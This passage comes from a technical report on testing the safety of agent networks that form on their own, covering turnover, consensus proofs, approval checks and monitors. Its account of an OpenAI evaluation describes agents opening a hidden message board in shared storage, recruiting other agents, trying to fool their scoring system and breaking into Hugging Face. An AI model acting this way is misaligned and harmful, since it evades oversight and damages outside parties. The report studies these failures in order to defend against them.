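An expelled agent may also keep its permissions. If the shop gives the database specialist a 24-hour access token and expels the specialist after one hour, the token may work for another 23 hours unless the shop cancels it. The specialist may also have shared credentials with other agents, and the shop may not know which ones because agents' identities aren't passed along an A2A chain. Agents that saved the specialist's card may keep sending it work even after it is deleted from the directory.

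### A churn test

A churn test should measure harm at stated rates of turnover. For example, the shop's planner could work through 1,000 tickets in a closed test environment, with invented customer data and a pool of about 20 outside agents. The tester would compare these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Arrivals | 0, 2 or 10 agents per 100 tickets |
| Departures, including removals | Enough to keep about 20 agents in the pool |
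| Hostile share of newcomers | 0%, 10% or 30% |
| Time from detection to removal | 0, 20 or 100 tickets |

Separate teams should run the agents and keep their own logs, as independent companies would. One team would control the hostile newcomers and could rewrite their cards, or withdraw the agents and bring them back under new names. The tester would know which agents were hostile but would not tell the planner or the other teams.

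If ten agents arrive per 100 tickets and 10% of them are hostile, one attacker arrives per 100 tickets on average. If detection takes 30 tickets and removal another 20, the average number of attackers present is 50/100 = 0.5. If removal takes 100 tickets instead, the average is 130/100 = 1.3. Each run needs a warm-up period because it starts with no attackers and takes time to reach these averages.

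To isolate the effect of turnover, the tester needs a comparison without turnover but with the same average number of attackers. For an average of 0.5, the tester could place one permanent attacker in half of the comparison runs and none in the other half. If more harm still occurs in the network with turnover, the cause may be lost reputations, leftover permissions or the planner's choice of newcomers, because the average number of attackers is the same.

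In some runs, the tester should set when attackers are removed, to measure how much harm faster removal would prevent. In other runs, the network should use its own procedures for reporting and expelling members, to measure how quickly it removes attackers. The tester should record when each attacker arrives, first causes harm, gets caught and loses its membership, and when anyone last uses the attacker's permissions. If anyone uses them after the expulsion, the removal was incomplete.

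The main results would be the share of tickets with a harmful action, the share the system resolves, and the number of honest agents it wrongly expels. The tester should also report how many jobs go to attackers, because their share of the pool can understate the shop's exposure. For example, attackers who make up 5% of the pool might win 20% of the jobs by writing attractive cards.

The results would then apply to a range of turnover rates rather than to a list of members. The shop could measure its own arrival rate and removal time and check whether they fall within the tested range. The hostile share of newcomers is harder to measure because undetected attackers look like honest members in the shop's logs, so the shop should plan for several values.

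A developer can test removal without running the full experiment. The shop can arrange with a friendly supplier to expel the supplier's agent without warning the other members, then check for several days whether the agent can still use its token, read updates or receive work.

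## Networks observed outside any test design

Testers of an agent network normally know which agents can communicate, even if the agents decide whether to do so. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents formed a network inside an OpenAI evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart. Researchers have also studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and left a large public record. Both networks contain connections that no experimenter chose, and both are larger than any network tested in a laboratory.

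### A graph that should have had no edges

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, and they were not meant to communicate. But the agents shared an internal service for downloading software packages, and some began leaving messages for one another in its storage.

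Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the later attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The network developed as follows:

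| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the shared service, which erases an earlier message board |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the new runs start work |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Some agents are exchanging messages again |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent sets up what becomes the main board |
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages, not counting files |
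| 6 hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

OpenAI cut every existing connection on 6 July, but agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the new runs starting. Cutting the connections had little lasting effect because whatever led the agents to form them was still there. The later growth wasn't all due to agents drawing in others, since OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and many of these found the board too.

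### Coordinators and recruiters

About ten hours after the main board appeared, its founder handed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger remaining budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% at the start to around 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier, though these estimates are uncertain.

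The agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this one coordinator. With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even at 15%, the coordinator would have influenced the work of about 180 other agents, many of them indirectly.

The coordinator also assigned some long-running agents to recruit others. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. A parent agent can set the role and permissions of a helper it creates, but these recruits already existed. The recruiters had no authority over them and relied on persuasion.

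Coordination didn't depend on one agent for long. Other agents directed much of the attack on 11 July, and yet another was coordinating work on 13 July, after the earlier leaders had stopped. In Dochkina's experiments, the quality of a group's work recovered after she removed its best-connected agent. If a developer tried to break up an unauthorised network by removing its best-connected agent, another might soon take over.

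The agents also ran into identity problems common in open networks. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Who joined the attack

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they looked for a way to fool the system scoring their answers. Some expected to find information about that system at Hugging Face. The agents eventually got into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

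About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. That leaves about 170 to 220 participants among the other 670 or so agents, or 25% to 33%. Some of those agents had presumably stopped before the attack began or arrived after it had wound down, so the overall 58% understates how readily agents joined when they had the chance.

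Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| An assignment from another agent, or an agreed division of work | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined without an assignment, and blocking the coordinators' messages might not have kept them out because they could still learn of the attack from the board. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent showed that a first step worked.

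The high rate at which agents joined the network doesn't measure how much it influenced them. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and many had the same reason to want information about the scoring system. Some might have attacked Hugging Face on their own if they had found a way.

The decline is just as hard to interpret. The 11 agents that a language model identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, as one would expect if the network depended on them. But many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, and the attack had not produced the information the agents were after. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs but don't know the cause.

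### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not run the internal model themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI commented on drafts of their report and could remove non-public information from it. They say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

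The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These later turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. A graph based on them would have omitted most of the network and exaggerated the share of attackers.

OpenAI then supplied transcripts of agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check this set, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to their senders. They traced 93 to the exact action and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. The set was therefore nearly complete for the main board, but agents also communicated elsewhere. Some of the records were also unreliable, which limits any reconstruction of the graph.

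There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to analyse it. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

### Earlier signs and impossible tasks

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first such message to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the shared storage asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found similar notes the next day and started adding their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed activity on the message board.

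On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. OpenAI replaced the service, but its incident response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

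OpenAI also found that the network formed around particular tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. In the terms of the deployment-risk formula, *p*(*G* | *x*) depended heavily on the task and the budget. A short pilot test with solvable tasks could easily have shown a set of isolated agents. (The internal model's training to collaborate with other agents probably contributed as well.)

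### Edges through shared resources

A developer can look for connections of this kind before any agent uses them. For each resource *s*, let *W<sub>as</sub>* be 1 if agent *a* can change something in it and 0 otherwise, and let *R<sub>bs</sub>* be 1 if agent *b* can detect the change. Agent *a* can then influence agent *b* through a shared resource whenever

Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *W<sub>as</sub>R<sub>bs</sub>* > 0

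A single data store that every agent can read and write connects them all. With 1,200 agents, it creates 1,200 × 1,199 one-way channels, or about 1.4 million.

Suppose the online shop runs its coder and tester in separate sandboxes, but both use the same package store. The developer can have the coder save a harmless marker there and check whether the tester can find it. If the tester can, the developer could give each agent its own copy of the store or make the shared one read-only. The test should cover anything one agent can change and another can see, including file names and error messages.

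Shared storage can also connect agents that never run at the same time. Wijk and colleagues report that a later group of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages. In the shop, a note from Monday's coder could influence Friday's tester. An evaluator who records only the agents currently running will miss this connection, and one who doesn't clear the storage between runs may mistake a single long experiment for several independent ones.

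OpenAI had no matching group of agents with private storage, so the incident lacks the comparison that Abrahamsson and colleagues made in their experiment.

### Moltbook's graph

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw and check the site every few hours. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found only 55,932 that had posted in the first two weeks.

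Li drew an edge from agent A to agent B if A had commented on a post by B. The graph had 22,620 agents and 68,207 edges, or about three per agent. Only 371 pairs of agents had commented on each other's posts, so 742 edges, or 1.09%, were reciprocated, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, report reciprocity of 4.1% among 27,269 agents over nine days.

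Missing data may partly explain the low measured reciprocity of 1.09%. Li's data contain only 11.6% of the comments from the period, because collection became selective after 5 February. If that 11.6% were a random sample, and no agent had commented on another's posts more than once, the true rate would be about 1.09/0.116 ≈ 9%. The sample wasn't random, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that true reciprocity could be several times the measured rate and still be low.

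The arrows in this graph also don't show the direction of influence. If A comments on B's post, the arrow points from A to B, but A has probably read something by B, so B has had a chance to influence A. The comment can influence B only if B reads it. An agent that reads a post and acts on it without commenting adds no edge to the graph. Low reciprocity therefore shows little conversation, but a malicious post could still affect many readers.

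*Let There Be Claws* (2026) compares a network built from directed comments with one built from *co-participation*, which connects agents that take part in the same discussion. If 20 agents comment on one post, the first method gives 20 edges, while connecting every pair of participants, including the post's author, gives 210. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that central agents repeatedly engage with less connected ones, and that the number of interactions grows with the number of agents much as in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns against treating such patterns as evidence of social behaviour, since a few long-range links can give a sparse network a "small-world" structure even if agents have no sustained exchanges.

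Moltbook's feed seems to have determined much of which agents met. Li classified 85.9% of first contacts as an agent responding to a new post in its feed, and only 0.8% as the result of a direct mention. If Moltbook changed how it ranked posts, the network could therefore change even if every agent stayed the same.

Membership changed quickly. Two-thirds of the agents in Li's data first posted after the initial observation window of about ten days. Of the 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in that window, 474 (75.4%) posted nothing in the following days. Some may have kept reading, and others may have dropped out because a security breach forced every owner to log in again. Even so, a safety test of the first week's members would have covered only a minority of the agents that posted within two weeks.

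### Human-driven and autonomous accounts

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats Moltbook as a society in which no human users take part, but that assumption is doubtful. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, and the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post directly as any agent.

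To separate autonomous from human-influenced activity, Li measured how regularly each account posted, using the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average). Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li could not classify the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts.

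These labels need caution. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

√(1 − *p*)

An agent would have to post on more than 75% of its visits to count as autonomous, so one that was selective about what it posted would fail the test even with no human involved. The accounts that passed had a median of 11.3 posts a day, about one every two hours, but Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits, so many of these accounts may have been running on a person's script.

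Li checks the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, but the paper is inconsistent about which accounts returned first. Li reports that human-influenced accounts did, because their owners had to log in again. Elsewhere, Li explains a rise in autonomous accounts after the restart by saying that they didn't need a new login and resumed before the human operators did. The method probably detects some human involvement, but the percentages are too uncertain to use as rates.

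The evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, though their comments were more varied than usual. A graph that treats the accounts as four independent agents would overstate how many separate participants supported what they posted.

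### Harmful content and its effects

*Form Without Function* (2026) classifies 688,418 of Moltbook's posts and comments (27.6%) as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten authors wrote 20.5% of these. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report a similar figure, 28.7%, but for content that touches on safety-related themes, which could include a warning about an attack.

Classifying posts from these networks takes judgement. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), specialists reviewed the labels a model had assigned. A cybersecurity expert separately checked the posts the model had flagged as potentially malicious and confirmed that they contained signs of technical threats. This doesn't show that any agent acted on those posts.

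Some results concern how harmful content enters the graph. In *Form Without Function*, only 19.9% of malicious comments appeared under posts with the same label, so most were replies to something less harmful or harmful in a different way. A filter that checked only posts would miss these comments. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal content, although comments criticising those posts would also count as engagement.

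No Moltbook study seems to have tested whether an agent's place in the graph affects its chance of causing harm. The studies report the network and the harmful content but don't connect them. Connecting them would require comparing what agents did after reading a malicious post with what similar agents did without seeing it. Because Moltbook controls the feed, it could create a fair comparison by randomly choosing which agents see a harmless test instruction in otherwise identical feeds.

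*The Moltbook Files* (2026) raises the possibility of harm that doesn't depend on agents talking to one another. It describes Moltbook as having a thin social structure and weak interactions. But when the researchers trained models on Moltbook content, the models became less aligned and less factually accurate. Developers often collect training data from the web without checking its source, so a Moltbook post could influence a future model that never joins the site.

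### From observed cases to rates

The Hugging Face incident shows that a network can form where the design allows none, so a safety argument cannot rest on isolation alone. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to estimate how often this happens. It launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the main board could have been 6% of them if there were 20,000, or 1.3% if there were 90,000.

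The agents' decisions also weren't independent, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200 for estimating how often a network like this turns to attacking an outside company. The earlier message boards suggest that the network itself wasn't a fluke, at least for those models in that environment.

Harmful networks are more likely to be investigated than harmless ones. Suppose agents form 50 unauthorised networks and one of them attacks another company. If only that one becomes public, the harm rate among known cases is 100%, although the true rate is 2%.

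Comparing agents on the board with agents that never found it wouldn't isolate the network's effect, because those on it were far more likely to have unsolved tasks. A fair comparison would require running the same model on the same tasks in a sealed environment, once with shared storage and once with private storage. OpenAI has since shut down the internal model and locked away its weights.

OpenAI reports that adding its production instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and doesn't show whether agents with those safeguards would still form a network. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the incident, so it may already have the records needed to count how often agents found an unplanned channel and how often they then did something harmful.

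## Guarantees and limits meant to hold for any network

Developers can't test every network that agents might form, so they would like a safety claim that holds for all of them. Researchers have proved several such claims, mostly for sensors, robots and other conventional software. Each proof covers many networks but assumes that something else stays fixed, such as the number of faulty neighbours an agent may have, the types of agent that may join, or the program that carries out the agents' actions. The proofs are useful for language-model agents only if that assumption holds for them.

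### Agreeing on a number despite liars

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied agents that each start with a number, such as a sensor reading, and try to agree on one value. Some agents are faulty and may send anything. The honest agents don't know which ones are faulty or what the network looks like beyond their own neighbours. In each round of an algorithm called W-MSR, an honest agent takes three steps:

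1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
2. It discards up to *F* of the highest numbers above its own and up to *F* of the lowest numbers below its own.
3. It replaces its number with a weighted average of its own number and those that remain.

Here *F* is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any honest agent may have.

Suppose seven agents in the online shop estimate a fair refund, all of them exchange messages, and *F* is 1. Six honest agents start at $10, $12, $14, $16, $18 and $20, and the seventh always reports $1,000. The agent at $14 discards $1,000 and $10 and averages the rest to get $16. After one round, every honest estimate is $15 or $16. Without the discarding step, all six would have moved to about $156.

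However, the same step can make honest agents ignore one another. For example, suppose there are two teams of four, in which all teammates exchange messages and each agent has one contact on the other team. If one team starts at $10 and the other at $20, then with *F* = 1 every agent discards its contact's number, and the teams never agree even though every agent is honest. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since removing any three agents would leave the rest connected.

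LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A graph is *r-robust* if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives messages from at least *r* agents outside its own group. New information can then always enter one of the groups. W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement if the graph is (2*F* + 1)-robust, according to a theorem in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012). The graph of the two teams is only 1-robust, and it would need to be 3-robust for each agent to tolerate one faulty neighbour.

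In a complete graph of seven agents, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, so each of them hears from at least four outsiders. The graph is therefore 4-robust. That is enough for *F* = 1, but *F* = 2 requires a 5-robust graph. In a star of seven agents, two outer agents can each form a group of one, and each hears only from the hub. The star is therefore only 1-robust, and the theorem allows no faulty neighbours.

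The requirement can't be relaxed for every graph, because *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some 2*F*-robust networks fail. But individual graphs can tolerate more faulty agents than the theorem guarantees. According to the slides *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a network can tolerate *F* faulty agents that tell different neighbours different things exactly when the honest agents on their own form an (*F* + 1)-robust network. If two of the seven agents in the complete graph are faulty, the other five form a 3-robust network, so the group can tolerate two.

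If the graph changes during the run, the honest agents can still reach agreement as long as it is (2*F* + 1)-robust in every round and no honest agent ever has more than *F* faulty neighbours. If the graph becomes too sparse for a few rounds, the honest agents may stop moving towards agreement, but their numbers stay within the range of honest values because they still discard the extremes. If an honest agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours, a false value can survive the discarding and pull the agent's number out of that range. In a network that recruits new agents, a hostile newcomer is therefore a more serious problem than a missing link.

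The slides also give a rule for admitting newcomers. The simplest version is that an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust if each newcomer receives messages from at least *r* existing members. A developer can apply this rule without rechecking the whole graph, but it protects only the network's structure and doesn't rule out a faulty newcomer.

### From numbers to language models

A system that would otherwise choose small, sparse graphs must add agents and channels to get this guarantee. To be 3-robust, a network needs at least five agents, each with at least three incoming channels. ARG-Designer's graphs averaged three agents in one test, and a three-agent graph cannot be 3-robust.

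Checking the requirement is also slow. A direct check compares every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents, or 966 pairs for seven agents and about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> for 50. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) calls the check computationally prohibitive for large networks and notes that W-MSR also needs an estimate of the number of malicious agents. The paper tests an alternative in which agents keep giving some weight to their own starting values, which makes them harder to mislead but reduces how closely they agree. This did better than W-MSR in a simulation with two malicious agents and only three neighbours per agent.

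Language-model agents break more basic assumptions. Their messages have no highest or lowest value to discard, and an agent has to read a message to judge it, which may be enough for the message to influence the agent. The theory also assumes that honest agents stay honest. In *NetSafe*, agents that accepted a false claim then argued for it, so the number of faulty neighbours could rise during a run without any new agents joining. Agreement also doesn't show that the agents are safe, since one of the seven may be copying the customer database even if they all agree on a $15 refund.

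Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, adapt the idea of discarding outliers to text. Their rule, SecMAS, takes answers to the same subtask from several agents with the same role, converts them into vectors, and selects the one most similar to a sufficiently large subset of the others. They prove a lower bound on how similar the selected answer is to the correct one, and an upper bound on how similar it is to an answer the attacker chose. In their experiments, SecMAS withstood all the attacks they tried, while attacks on some existing rules succeeded every time.

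SecMAS relies on most agents in each group being honest, so hostile recruits could defeat it. Similarity of meaning is also a weak check on details, because an instruction to send a refund to account 4417 means almost the same as one that names account 4471.

### When members can multiply

Other guarantees limit the number of hostile agents in the whole network. The one-third limit mentioned earlier applies to *Byzantine agreement*, in which the members must reach the same decision even if some of them lie, stay silent or say different things to different people. When messages may arrive late, this requires

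3*f* < *n*

where *n* is the number of members and *f* the number of hostile ones. Ten agents can therefore tolerate three.

Suppose ten agents vote on whether to install a patch. Up to three may be hostile and never answer, so the system can't wait for more than seven votes. Any two groups of seven share at least four agents, and at least one of those is honest. An honest agent won't vote both ways, so one group can't approve the patch while another rejects it.

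Now one of the hostile agents recruits a hostile helper, so four of the eleven agents are hostile. The system still can't wait for more than seven votes, but two groups of seven may share only three agents, all hostile. These three can tell one group to install the patch and the other to reject it. The network would need 13 members to tolerate four hostile ones.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur described the same problem for identities. He argued that one party in an open network can pretend to be many unless a trusted authority vouches for identities or unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources hold. An agent's helpers may be real, separate programs, but if one attacker controls them all, they affect a vote in the same way as false identities.

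The shop could give votes only to the original ten agents and let each recruit act under its creator's vote. An agent could then create a hundred helpers without changing *n* or *f*. But an honest specialist's warning would count only if its creator passed it on. In an open network, somebody would have to check that each company has only one vote, so strangers could no longer join freely.

Limiting votes doesn't make the voters independent. If all ten agents run on the same model, a poisoned document that fools one may fool them all, raising *f* from zero to ten without any agent recruiting another. An agreement protocol also doesn't stop ten honest agents from agreeing on a harmful action.

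### Proofs for any number of agents

A *model checker* is a program that searches the states a system can reach for any that break a given rule. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in 20 states, five agents have 3.2 million combinations and ten have about 10<sup>13</sup>.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this growth with a *cutoff*, a number of agents for which a successful check also covers systems of every other size. Suppose the shop's agents must hold a lock before they refund an order, and the rule is that no two agents refund the same order at once. Any breach involves two agents. If adding agents to a system of three makes nothing new possible, then a successful check of three agents also shows that 300 agents would follow the rule.

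The hard part is proving that a cutoff exists. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every system, but they identify a class of systems for which their method works. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that for some other classes, the earlier procedures first check whether a cutoff exists and stop without a result if it doesn't.

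Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this work to agents that join and leave during a run. Verifying these systems is also undecidable in general, but they found one class for which a program can always reach an answer and a partial procedure for another. They also built a tool, MCMAS-OP. The Imperial College London page that distributes it, *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, still describes it as experimental.

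*On the Formal Verification of Diffusion Phenomena in Open Dynamic Agent Networks* (Belardinelli and Grossi, 2015) presents the model closest to self-forming agent networks. Its agents can join and leave, and their actions can change the links between them. The model is used to ask whether something, such as information or a disease, will spread. A shop developer would ask the same about a malicious instruction that could reach the database agent. Answering such questions automatically requires a finite model that behaves like the open system, and *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* shows that one can be built only under specific conditions.

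Many of these methods work for any number of agents, but only if each agent is a copy of a known type with written rules for what it does in each state. Nobody has such rules for a language model. Its state includes all the text it has read, its responses can vary at random, and a vendor may replace the model overnight. There is also no fixed list of types when agents invent their own roles, and Dochkina's agents invented thousands.

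A developer can get around this by assuming that each model may send any message and make any request its permissions allow. The checker then examines only the ordinary software around the models. If the shop proves in this way that an expelled agent's access token never works again, the result holds for any model, prompt or communication graph, as long as the software matches the description. But the method can't show that a coder will refuse to write malware, because it assumes the coder may do anything its permissions allow. The developer can change models and prompts without repeating the proof, but has to repeat it after changing the permissions or the software that enforces them.

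Some proofs about open systems establish a property weaker than safety. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that PLATO's decision rule is well defined for any number of agents and tasks, which guarantees that an agent can always produce a decision, but not that the decision is good.

### Checks at the action

A developer can also leave the communication graph alone and check what agents try to do. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu and colleagues separate three structures that a single network diagram tends to merge:

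- The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorisation structure lists the sets of signers whose joint approval permits an action.
- The execution graph shows which agents can request an action from a tool, and whether the tool checks for approval first.

An agent may pass on a message that someone has approved a refund even if the agent has no right to approve the refund or request the payment. When an agent requests the payment, the payment tool runs a fixed program that accepts the request only if the approval is for this exact action, is recent enough and carries signatures from a qualified set of signers. The program doesn't use a language model to judge whether the approval looks genuine.

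Zhu and colleagues tested this with 48 tasks in which the approval was invalid. Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of the requests. Zhu and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so it isn't evidence of how well the models recognise bad approvals. But a test that counted requests would have rated two of the models very unsafe, even though the system blocked all of these actions.

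The main advantage for a network that forms itself is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the communication graph. If every route to the payment tool goes through the check, the probability of a payment with invalid approval is zero for every graph, including graphs with unplanned channels. In the deployment-risk formula, *r*(*G*, *x*) is then zero for this harm, so the developer doesn't need to know *p*(*G* | *x*).

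The check can't tell whether a valid approval is true. Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* as the smallest number of signers that an attacker must compromise to get a false claim approved:

*κ* = min |*Q*|, over all qualified sets of signers *Q*

The cut is 1 if one signature is enough, and 2 if signatures from any two of three signers are enough. In a test with Llama 4 Maverick on 80 tasks, the system never acted on a false claim when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, and always did when the attacker controlled that many. Llama was the only model to qualify for this test, partly because of how it behaved in a pilot, so the 100% rate may not apply to other models.

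The authority cut assumes that attackers have to compromise each signer separately. If each of three signers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is

3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.7%

But if all three are agents on the same model and the same text fools them all, the chance is still 5%. Recruitment can cause a similar failure, because an agent that can create helpers with signing rights can supply the second signature itself. The agents and the topology generator therefore must not control the list of signers, which ideally includes a person or a database that doesn't read the agents' messages.

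Stricter approval can also stop legitimate work. With the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on only 0.8% of true claims. Developers also have to decide in advance which actions need approval, so an agent that finds a new way to do a task may be blocked or may not be checked at all. For example, a payment check doesn't prevent an agent from pasting customer records into a message to an outside agent.

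Zhu and colleagues also found that, in all 257 cases, agents chose a safe way to continue after a refusal, but only once the researchers had given them the correct facts. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show that agents under pressure may look for another way in.

### A permitted set of graphs

A developer can restrict the system to tested graphs instead of proving something about every graph. A small program compares each proposed graph with a permitted set before any agent starts work. If the graph isn't in the set, the system uses a tested fallback or refers the decision to a person.

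The developer can define the set as a list of graphs or by a property, such as having no path from public text to the customer database. A list is easier to test but excludes harmless variations. A property allows more variety, but the developer must then either find a proof that covers every graph with that property or test a sample of them. Because harm depends on the task as well as the graph, permissions should apply to combinations of the two. For example, the tests of GPT-4o described earlier would support allowing the star for coding tasks but not for browser tasks.

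This changes what the developer can conclude from a test. In the earlier example, the tested graphs caused harm in 1% of their runs, but the untested 5% of runs left deployment risk anywhere between 0.95% and 5.95%. Suppose the system now sends that 5% to a fallback graph, and a test on those particular tickets finds harm in 4% of runs. The estimate becomes

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.15%

The drawback of the restriction is any loss of quality on those 5% of tickets, which the developer can measure by running the rejected graphs in a closed environment.

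Engineers have applied a similar idea to robots, whose communication links change as they move. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a controller to keep the network robust enough for the honest robots to follow their leaders despite malicious members. An agent system could similarly block changes that would take it outside the permitted set. In a complete graph of five agents, for instance, one departure leaves the graph only 2-robust, so the system would have to recruit a replacement before letting the agent leave. This works for planned departures but not for crashes, and an open network can't force an outside company's agent to stay.

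The developer has to keep adding graphs to the permitted set, or it will in effect become a fixed topology. The program should save each rejected graph with its ticket, so that the developer can test the common ones and add those that pass. A sudden rise in rejections is also a sign that the generator, the workload or an attacker's behavior has changed. The developer should retest the graphs already in the set after any change to the models, prompts or tools.

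The program also needs the graph of channels the agents actually use. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation had no permitted channels between them, so a check of the planned graph would have passed every run.

### Whether monitors work on unfamiliar graphs

A monitor that worked equally well on any graph would make a permitted set less important. Two recent systems have been tested for this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a neural network to recognise compromised agents from their messages and connections. After each round, it cuts the outgoing channels of the agents it flags. The researchers trained it on groups of eight and then used it on larger ones without retraining. The table shows the share of agents that behaved incorrectly after three rounds:

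| Agents | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

This is good evidence that the monitor carries over to larger networks. The monitor also reduced most attacks on chains, trees, stars and random graphs. It sometimes carried over less well to a different model than to a different graph. Its training data came from GPT-4o-mini. When attackers used tools against agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of misbehaving agents was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the monitor than without it on all four kinds of graph.

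The paper infers from these results that G-Safeguard should also work when the topology keeps changing, but doesn't test this. A generator might restore a cut channel or add a new agent to do the same job. The monitor also acts only after some agents have been compromised, so, like TodyComm's rerouting, it can't undo harm already done.

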